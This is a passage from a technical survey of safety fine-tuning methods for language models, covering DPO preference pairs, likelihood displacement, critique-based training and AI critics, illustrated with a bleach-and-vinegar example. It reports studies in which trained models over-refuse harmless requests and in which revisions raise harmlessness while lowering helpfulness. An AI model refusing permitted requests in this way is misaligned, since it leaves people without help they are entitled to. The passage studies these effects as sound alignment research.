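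They solved this by fine-tuning the teacher first. Every training example had the constitution in the prompt. Some used the model's own ordinary answers, and others used safe answers from stronger models that the original model had rewritten. Judges preferred the student trained with this teacher 77.8% of the time for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. General principles can therefore work without making a model unhelpful, but the teacher may need examples of how to apply them.

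A fair test of critiques would use the same prompts and student responses, and vary only whether the self-teacher sees a general instruction, a critique of the response, or both. It would need to include both harmful requests and benign questions that received dangerous answers, since the results may well differ between the two. When someone asks for a burglary plan, a model needs almost no guidance beyond "refuse", so a detailed critique might add little. Refusing would be the wrong correction for the bleach answer, and a general reminder to be safe helps only if the model can work out that the vinegar is the problem.

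In the coding experiments, error output and a correct solution worked better together than either did alone, so a critique might work best alongside a safe answer that the student wrote on another attempt. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO helps in open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. Critiques also take more work than instructions, because someone has to write a new one for every response, while OPSA uses the same two instructions for all 40,000 training prompts.

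## What a preference pair teaches about safety

The label on a preference pair doesn't identify what is wrong with the rejected response, so a model trained with DPO can learn from any difference between the two responses, even one unrelated to safety.

### Two pairs for one dangerous answer

A rejected response might be "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window". In a narrow pair, the chosen response is "mix bleach with water and open a window". In a broad pair, the chosen response opens with "Great question!" and gives five bulleted tips in a warm tone. It is 200 tokens long and mentions diluting bleach with water in the third bullet. Both chosen responses are safe, and most raters would prefer either to the rejected one.

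With the narrow pair, DPO can learn from little except the dangerous word. Suppose training lowers the probability of "vinegar" from 0.40 to 0.04 and raises that of "water" from 0.36 to 0.58. The probabilities for the bleach answer are again invented. Counting only that position, the gap $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ grows from zero to about 2.8, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

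The model can reduce the loss more easily on the broad pair. If training raises the log-probability of each of the 200 chosen tokens by only 0.25, the gap reaches 50 and the loss falls to about 0.007, even if the model still writes "vinegar" after "mix bleach with". The greeting and the bullets may also appear in thousands of other chosen responses, so learning them reduces the loss on all those pairs, while learning about vinegar reduces it on very few.

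Once a difference in style has made the gap large, further training on the pair barely changes the model. DPO scales each update by $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, which, with $\beta = 0.1$, falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a gap of 50. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) identifies this shrinking factor as a reason DPO struggles to keep raising the probability of safe responses.

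Models seem to learn whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 training pairs. They then had it do the same for a Llama 2 model's answers before and after DPO on that data. The two sets of differences had similar distributions, for relevant features such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone.

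Another experiment compared two ways of labelling the same responses. Each prompt had one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. When the Gemma response was always the chosen one, Llama-3.2-1B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model picked the better response in each pair, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time, the win rate rose to 20.0%. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the model trained on labels that always favoured Gemma picked up such habits. These experiments measured performance in general chat and did not measure harm.

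A chosen response can also be worse than the rejected one in some respect. If the safe bleach answer leaves out "open a window", DPO treats the omission as part of the improvement. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* by rewriting the instruction to fit the chosen response. If that response exceeds a 200-word limit, for instance, they change the instruction to require at least 200 words. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method beat DPO by 4.6 and 2.5 points on two instruction-following tests. It is poorly suited to safety, because reversing a rule against dangerous advice produces a request for dangerous advice.

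### Making the chosen response by revision

The narrow bleach pair is an extreme example of the pairs that CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions) produces. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to remove irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The model being trained writes the rejected response, and a stronger model lightly revises it to make the chosen one.

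They compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs, using 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts each time. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 Turbo for the revisions and most of the judging. Two measures show how close the responses in a pair are: the share of distinct tokens they have in common, and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. The last two columns give the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, at the best of 18 saved checkpoints.

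| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens (%) | Edits | Gain with DPO | Gain with best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's own | 43.1 | 1,108 | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two by Llama | Worse of the two | 39.1 | 1,258 | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two by other models | Worse of the two | 18.1 | 1,203 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
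| Stronger Preferred | New response by GPT-4 Turbo | Llama's own | 24.4 | 1,607 | −5.00 | 2.45 |

The comparison between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred is the most informative. CLAIR, which pairs Llama's answer with a revision of it, improved the model. Stronger Preferred, which pairs Llama's answer with a fresh one, made the model worse under DPO. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, so the quality of the writer can't explain the difference. Stronger Preferred gave its best result with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, so GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers were useful as examples to imitate but not when paired with Llama's.

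However, CLAIR's pairs aren't very narrow. They share only slightly more tokens than two independent answers from Llama do. In one example, about a table of five restaurants, the revision corrects the number in Paris from two to three but also adds a remark about Paris being a culinary capital. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness, so the chosen responses differ in style too.

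The 7.65-point gain also depended on a different loss. DPO rewards only a wider gap between the two responses. With $r(y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' alternative, APO-zero, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r(y_w)) + \sigma(r(y_l))$$

which separately pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. With plain DPO, CLAIR did worse than simply judging two of Llama's own answers, by 0.55 points to 4.00. On a later version of the same test the two were about level, at 5.05 and 5.20. Light revision therefore looks better than the alternatives only when the loss protects the chosen response. After the first steps of training, DPO behaved much like a second loss in the study that deliberately lowers the likelihood of both responses.

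### When both responses become less likely

The gap can widen even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose training on the narrow bleach pair lowers "vinegar" from 0.40 to 0.02 and "water" from 0.36 to 0.20. The loss still drops, from 0.69 to 0.58, because the rejected word has fallen much further. But the combined probability of all other words, including "ammonia", has risen from 0.24 to 0.78.

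In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The displacement is benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

The catastrophic kind occurred in training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained.

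A model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the token's fixed-length vector with the hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far. When each response in a preference pair is a single token, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

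A made-up example in two dimensions shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can favor "Yes". Let the first number measure disagreement and the second plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1.5, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1), which points away from disagreement because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement. Moving one unit in that direction raises the score of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 0.75 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.5, so the model learns to disagree less instead of learning to answer "No".

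For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two responses look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h(x, y_{w,<k}),\; \sum_{k'} h(x, y_{l,<k'}) \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h(x, y_{w,<k}) \Big\|^2$$

Here $h(x, y_{<k})$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The second term subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts more displacement.

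Suppose the embeddings of the chosen response add up to (3, 1). If the rejected response's embeddings also add up to (3, 1), the score is 10 − 10 = 0. If they add up to (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and displacement is less likely. If they add up to (6, 2), as they might for a similar response twice as long, the score is 20 − 10 = 10. Length therefore affects the score a great deal, and Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version when they filtered data.

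Researchers tested the CHES score by training three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback preference pairs, each group with a different level of similarity between chosen and rejected responses. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose in groups with low scores and fell further as scores increased in the other groups. Edit distance, which earlier work had linked to this drop, known as likelihood displacement, didn't predict it. Responses that share few words can still have similar representations inside the model.

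### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many other answers are about as good as the chosen one. But Razin and colleagues found it harmful when they used DPO to train two models to refuse more unsafe requests.

Following a common method for building preference pairs, each of the two models wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal ranked above a non-refusal, and a general-purpose reward model broke ties. Because both models had already had safety training, the two responses were both refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

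On the training prompts, DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No preference pair favored a response for being more helpful, so the drop wasn't a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals probably didn't cause the drop.

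A preference pair made of two refusals has the same problem as the pair "No" and "Never". Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also weakens much of what it shares with the preferred one, and some of the lost probability shifts to compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal. Training on this set with DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding likelihood training on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

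The same shortage of contrast affects written reasoning about safety. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sampled explanations from a Mixtral model after supervised safety training and found that the chosen and rejected explanations followed the safety policies almost equally well. A developer whose model is already fairly safe will therefore get many pairs that carry little information about safety, and the result from Razin and colleagues suggests that such pairs can do harm.

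### Whose responses to use

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that taking the chosen response from a better model, which increases the contrast within a pair, works badly for safety. They used 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and built pairs in seven ways for each of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every model first had supervised training on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples.

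After DPO, they gave each model harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o score 100 responses for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share that scored 5. The table gives the average, lowest and highest rates across the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success rate (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Model's own | 56.5 | 31–69 |
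| Larger model's response | Model's own | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o's response | Model's own | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| Original pair, labelled by people | Original pair | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3 | 1–29 |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for every model. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly depended on how the pairs were built, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the difference in safety.

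Wang and colleagues think the style of the stronger models' responses revealed which response was the chosen one. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, whereas the model's own best and worst responses overlapped. The broad bleach pair would produce the same pattern.

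However, they couldn't find the stylistic cue. They took pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, which had given an attack success rate of 51%, and removed likely cues one at a time. Matching the average lengths brought the rate to 49%, matching relevance to the prompt brought it to 53%, and removing formatting marks brought it to 60%. None of these three features explains the result alone, though style may still be responsible in some less obvious way.

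The labels may also explain part of the result. In the three worst methods, the model's own response was always labeled as rejected, even if it was safe. All six models had already been through safety training, so some of those responses were probably refusals, and DPO would have pushed the model away from refusing in its own words. In the methods with "best" and "worst" in the table, a reward model compared the responses first. The pool of 11 models included GPT-4o and the larger models, yet pairs from it gave a rate of 22.2%, less than half the rate for pairs with a fixed winner. Checking which response was better may therefore have mattered more than avoiding other models' text.

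A second measure in the study gives a different ranking. It counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By this measure, training on responses from the pool of 11 models worked at least as well as training on the model's own responses in all six cases. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rates were 12% with the pool and 68% with the model's own responses, compared with 5% and 3% when GPT-4o scored the responses. The model trained on its own responses was evidently avoiding harm without using the usual phrases, so the phrase search counted many of its safe responses as successful attacks.

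Developers now commonly build preference pairs from the model's own responses. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the model being trained writes four responses to each safety prompt, a judge scores their safety from 1 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. The developers drop pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn mainly from differences in length.

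This recipe doesn't always work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to train a small Brazilian Portuguese model for safety with DPO, one of them using pairs that the model had generated. The model tended to comply with harmful requests, and it went on complying even though the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened during training. A good training curve is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the pairs with GPT-4o's responses.

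### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies measured similarity in different ways, so their advice may conflict less than it seems to. CLAIR favours similar responses, the work on displacement warns against them, and *More is Less* warns against responses that are too easy to tell apart.

| Study | Measure of similarity | Outcome tested | Pairs that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Shared tokens and edits | General ability | Own response against a stronger model's new one |
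| Razin and colleagues | Hidden embeddings | Refusal of unsafe requests | Two refusals or two non-refusals |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear classifier on the whole dataset | Harmful responses | Own response against one from another source |

The results in the first and third rows largely agree. Stronger Preferred and the pairs with GPT-4o's responses are the same kind of pair, and both gave poor results with DPO, though on different tests.

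How well a classifier can separate chosen from rejected responses also depends on the whole dataset, so separability can be low even when the difference within each pair is clear. If one pair replaces "vinegar" with "water" and the next corrects the dose of a medicine, a person who knows the subject can easily tell which response is safer, but no single stylistic feature marks all the chosen responses. Two refusals are also hard to separate, but there the reason is that neither is safer. Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success rates at moderate separability, which fits this account, since the responses in pairs that are very hard to separate may not differ in safety.

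Huang and Goyal's DCRM score (distance-calibrated reward margin) expresses the same idea as a ratio:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The numerator represents the wanted difference and grows with $r_\Delta$, the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model. The denominator measures the total difference by adding the number of token edits, $e_\Delta$, and the gap between the log-probabilities that the original model gives the two responses, $p_\Delta$. If a reward model scores both safe bleach answers 2 points above the dangerous one, the numerator is 0.38 for each pair. The narrow pair, with one edit and a log-probability gap of 0.1, scores about 0.18, while the broad pair, with 195 edits and a gap of 150, scores about 0.001.

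Across many datasets, the average DCRM correlated more strongly with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.59) than any of its three parts did. Choosing pairs only for their small differences raised a Llama 2 model's win rate from 12.6% to only 14.8%, while also counting the reward margin raised it to 22.4%. These were again tests of general chat, and a safety version would need a reward model that detects danger.

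A better DCRM doesn't rule out displacement. The narrow bleach pair has an excellent DCRM, but its two responses are nearly identical, so the model may well represent them similarly. CLAIR's weak first result with plain DPO and much better result with APO-zero are what we would expect from displacement, although nobody seems to have computed CHES scores for CLAIR's pairs. So under plain DPO, light revisions isolate the fault precisely but may still lower the probability of the correction.

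There is also some evidence that mixing sources can be harmless. Razin and colleagues also trained on SORRY-Bench responses written by various other models and labelled by people, and found no displacement or loss of refusals. However, they tested on the same kind of prompts as in the training data, so the test may not have exposed a model that had learned only superficial cues.

For safety, the best pair therefore has a chosen response that is clearly safer, otherwise resembles what the model would write, and is good in its own right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response largely limits what DPO can achieve, and that a bigger contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. For example, a refusal would contrast sharply with the bleach recipe but would still be the wrong correction.

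### Repairing the loss

Developers can't always rebuild their pairs, and several papers from 2026 change the loss instead. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, add a term that keeps both responses near their original probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(y)\big)$$

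The first term trains the model to prefer the chosen response, and the positive number $\tau$ weakens its effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The second term is zero when a response is as probable as it was before training, and it grows as the probability rises or falls from that level. Before multiplication by $\beta$, doubling or halving the probability adds a penalty of 0.06, and a tenfold change adds 0.55. DPO has no comparable penalty when both responses become less likely together.

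Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, made the models resist harmful requests well but led to more over-refusal and poorer answers. Another method, Suan, came close to DPO on safety without either problem. On Gemma 2, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

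Displacement coincided with too many refusals here but too few in the SORRY-Bench experiments, probably because the preference pairs differed. PKU-SafeRLHF often pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, which pushes the model towards refusal, and a model pushed too far also refuses harmless requests. Pairs of two refusals, as used in the SORRY-Bench experiments, don't push the model towards refusal in this way.

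Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, study another imbalance, a difference in how strongly a model associates the chosen and rejected responses with their prompt. They estimate this association using mutual information, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with it. They split 20,000 safety pairs into two halves by how much this quantity differed between the two responses. The half with larger differences produced a wider gap between the responses during training but a slightly less safe model. Mistral-7B scored 1.3 points lower on one safety test and 4 points lower on another than when trained on the other half.

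Their method, B-DPO, gives less weight to the response with the higher mutual information $I$. The chosen response's $\Delta$ is multiplied by

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x, y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x, y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x, y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

and the rejected response's by $\lambda_l = 2 - \lambda_w$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a chosen response that has twice the mutual information of the rejected one gets a weight of about 0.52, against 1.48 for the rejected one. A further factor keeps the overall size of each update the same as in DPO.

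Qwen2-7B responded safely to 80.5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT before training, 84.0% after DPO and 92.0% after B-DPO. The reason for B-DPO's gain is less clear. Using only the balancing weights gave 85.3%, and using only the factor for update size gave 86.6%, so balancing contributed less on its own. Zhao and colleagues also didn't include over-refusal in their safety tests, because they used only the unsafe half of XSTest and omitted the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Suan's main advantage over DPO was in over-refusal, so it is hard to compare with B-DPO.

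Other proposals explain displacement differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO's failure to account for responses outside the pair, and adds a term that acts mostly on tokens with very low probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs that look similar to the model as noisy comparisons, which should not feed directly into a fixed loss. A better loss can limit the damage, but it can't supply a safety difference that the pair lacks, so a pair in which both responses recommend vinegar can't teach the model to recommend water.

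### Building natural safe responses

The chosen response in a safety pair is often a stock refusal, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) that this makes safety training easy to undo. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". In a separate experiment, a model learned to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal in roughly 100 training steps, about as many as it needed to learn a fixed, unrelated sentence. A stock refusal has little connection to the particular request, so the model can learn it without learning why the request is dangerous.

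The NEST method selects for safe responses that engage with the request. For DPO, the model in training writes 50 responses to each prompt. One model gives each response a helpfulness score $r$, and another gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative for safe responses. Among the safe responses, NEST chooses the one with the lowest product $r \times c$. A curt refusal with $r = 0.5$ and $c = -4$ has a product of $-2$, while a useful explanation with $r = 3$ and $c = -2$ has a product of $-6$, so NEST chooses the explanation even though it is slightly less safe by the harm score. The rejected response is the most harmful of the 50, if any are unsafe. If none are safe, NEST skips the prompt.

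For the bleach question, this rule would favour good cleaning advice over a refusal. Both responses would also come from the same model, which avoids the mismatch in style that Wang and colleagues suspected. But the rule doesn't match the two responses in length or content, so they could still differ in many ways besides safety.

Zhang and colleagues compared NEST with the original safe and unsafe pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured the share of AdvBench requests that led to a harmful response after DPO, and again after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which often weakens safety.

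| Model | Original pairs: after DPO (%) | NEST: after DPO (%) | Original pairs: after further fine-tuning (%) | NEST: after further fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

The Alpaca result is the most useful for judging the pairs because an Alpaca-7B model also wrote the original responses, so NEST's advantage there can't come simply from switching to the model's own kind of text. It could come from more natural safe responses, or from choosing from 50 candidates, which allows a much larger difference in safety within each pair.

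Natural responses helped more in supervised fine-tuning than in DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained models on explanations of why a request was harmful. After further fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 60.6% of requests if it had learned from these explanations and 79.8% if it had learned from stock refusals. With DPO, natural responses had an advantage of only 2 to 4 points, and Mistral went from almost no harmful responses to more than 70% whichever pairs it had learned from.

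## Accuracy and specificity of critiques

A critique can point to the fault in a response, which a preference label can't do. But CUT penalises whatever is marked as a fault in the critique, without checking that the fault is real. A critique that isn't specific enough may make the wrong words more likely, or may not make any words more likely.

### A missed, an invented and a vague fault

The table shows how four critiques of "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window" affect the first part of CUT's loss. The threshold $\lambda$ is 1.2, as in the released code, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. With no judgment in the prompt, the model gives "vinegar" a probability of 0.40, "open" 0.30 and "bleach" 0.50. The probabilities here and in the table are invented. The last column shows the push on each word's raw score, before averaging over the response.

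| Critique | Word | Probability with critique | Probability with fake praise | Flagged? | Push on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "Bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas." | "vinegar" | 0.60 | 0.30 | Yes | −0.24 |
| Misses the danger: "It doesn't say how much bleach to use." | "vinegar" | 0.31 | 0.30 | No | +0.60 |
| Invents a fault: "Fresh air stops bleach from working." | "open" | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | −0.21 |
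| Same | "vinegar" | 0.31 | 0.30 | No | +0.60 |
| Vague: "This advice is unsafe." | "bleach" | 0.62 | 0.50 | Yes | −0.31 |
| Same | "vinegar" | 0.35 | 0.30 | No | +0.60 |

The complaint about the amount of bleach is true but does as much damage as praise would. The complaint about an invented fault does the same damage and also discourages the advice about ventilation. The vague complaint correctly calls the answer unsafe but doesn't say why, so the model has to infer the reason, and "bleach" is the word it most associates with danger. With $\lambda = 1.1$, the vague complaint would also narrowly flag "vinegar".

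A critic doesn't need to miss a fault often to limit what training can achieve. Suppose CUT trains repeatedly on copies of this one answer, and a share $q$ of the critiques name the vinegar. If $p$ is the current probability of "vinegar" and $w$ is the weight on the penalty, the upward and downward pushes cancel when

$$q\,w\,p = (1-q)(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1-q}{1-q+qw}$$

With $w = 0.60$, a critic that catches the vinegar 90% of the time leaves the word's probability at about 0.16. Reducing that probability to 0.02 requires a critic that catches it about 99% of the time. Safe answers elsewhere in the data or a larger $\alpha$ would also lower the probability. But as the word becomes less likely, the penalty weakens and the reinforcement from each miss gets stronger, so CUT needs a critic that misses less often as it gets closer to removing a fault.

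### AI judges trained for CUT

Human critiques are expensive, and using GPT-4 assumes that a much stronger model already exists. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to train a judge from the model they were correcting, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They trained one judge on 3,000 of GPT-4's judgments and another on 5,000. Each judge then evaluated the chat model's responses to 1,000 new instructions, and the researchers used CUT to train the chat model on those evaluations.

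The judge trained on 5,000 examples raised the chat model's scores by 3.02 points on TruthfulQA and 4.17 on AlpacaEval, neither of which measures harm. The judge trained on 3,000 had little effect. One round with 1,000 judgments from GPT-4 itself had raised the same scores by 5.12 and 8.66 points, so the judge trained on 5,000 examples delivered roughly half of that benefit.

Xu and colleagues found that the judges' judgments were often inaccurate and far worse than GPT-4's. Inaccurate judgments lead CUT to flag sound tokens and miss faulty ones. Adding the 1,317 Shepherd judgments to the judge's training data made the judge worse, and it produced critiques such as "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100." If 100 was right, CUT would probably penalise the correct number, because a response containing "100" matches a critique that calls 100 incorrect.

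The same Shepherd judgments had worked well when CUT trained on them directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that Shepherd's mathematics and reasoning tasks were too hard for a 13-billion-parameter judge. Writing a correction is harder than reading one, because the writer has to find the right answer. A judge that can't find it may learn only the form of a correction, declaring one number wrong and another right.

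GPT-4's judgments may have reached a limit as well. In the fifth round of answering, judging and training, the chat model's AlpacaEval score fell by one point. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could be due to errors in GPT-4's judgments or to gaps in the chat model's knowledge that no judgment could fill. Current models are much better critics than a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, but a judge built from the model it corrects will still tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if the model recommends adding vinegar to bleach, its judge will probably approve that advice.

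### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Inaccurate critiques do less damage in some other methods. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used critiques to make a model harmless without human labels for harm. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw harmful answers. In one example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When asked how its answer is harmful, the model replies that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. It is then asked to rewrite the answer, and it advises against hacking.

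The model went through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with one of 16 written principles chosen at random. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that some of the critiques written by a 52-billion-parameter model were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. The paper also tested asking for a revision without a critique. Small models wrote more harmless revisions with a critique, but for large models it made no noticeable difference.

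As in imitation learning from language feedback, a false criticism matters only if it changes the rewrite. The revision request also includes an instruction to remove harmful content, which a large model can follow without a critique. However, a harmlessness score is a poor test of whether a critique was fair, because an overstated critique pushes the model to remove more, which can only raise that score. As the number of revisions grew, harmlessness scores rose while helpfulness scores fell. In the bleach example, a critique that condemned all use of bleach would lead to a harmless answer that no longer helps with cleaning.

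### Critics that help people

In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in summaries with and without critiques written by a model. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but people also found more major and critical ones. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used, which suggests the critiques were usable. However, someone who missed a flaw on their own may also miss a slight error in a critique of it.

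*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a stronger critic trained to review computer code. Each of its comments quotes the code it refers to, which shows where the problem is, unlike a general comment such as "this advice is unsafe". To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should find. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they didn't already know where the bug was.

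On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critics also found problems that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code, that a first annotator had rated flawless. People then reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6% received such a low rating. So the critic was useful for choosing what to check, but most of its reports didn't reveal a serious problem, and a method that trained on all of them would penalise a lot of sound text.

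The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + k \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose a critique with one comment scores 1.0, a critique with three comments scores 0.4, and each comment adds $k$ to the total. With $k = 0.2$, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With $k = 0.5$, they are 1.5 and 1.9, so the longer one does. A developer can therefore change the balance between score and number of comments without retraining the critic.

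McAleese and colleagues couldn't determine the best balance, since that would require a separate training run for each setting. They concede that the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was still "quite high". People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer, mostly because they deleted its bad comments.

For CUT, failing to flag a harmful word and wrongly flagging a harmless one have similar effects on the model. Missing "vinegar" changes the push on its raw score by 0.84, from −0.24 to +0.60, and wrongly flagging "open" changes its push by 0.91, from +0.70 to −0.21. But missing "vinegar" is worse for the user, because recommending it could put someone in hospital. A developer working on safety therefore has reason to accept more false alarms than one working on style, up to the point where the model starts to avoid harmless advice.

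### Right verdicts with bad critiques

Most tests of AI judges check the verdict, because a program can compare it with a known label. But a judge might call the bleach answer unsafe because the user wasn't told to wear goggles. The verdict is correct, but the critique doesn't mention the vinegar, so CUT would still make the word "vinegar" more likely.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by having people assess critiques from an existing benchmark. That benchmark counts a critique as good whenever its verdict on a solution is right.

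| Quality of critique | Right verdict (%) | Wrong verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 55.3 | 14.6 |
| Low | 26.0 | 4.1 |

About a third of the critiques with a correct verdict were poor (26.0 of 81.3), while most of those with a wrong verdict were good. For example, a judge can notice a real error in a calculation and still conclude that the solution is correct.

*RealCritic* scores a critique by the correction it leads to. The model reads a solution, critiques it and then writes a corrected one, and it gets credit only if the final answer is right. The test uses eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Of the models Tang and colleagues compared, only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved on its own solutions this way, and some of the others made theirs worse.

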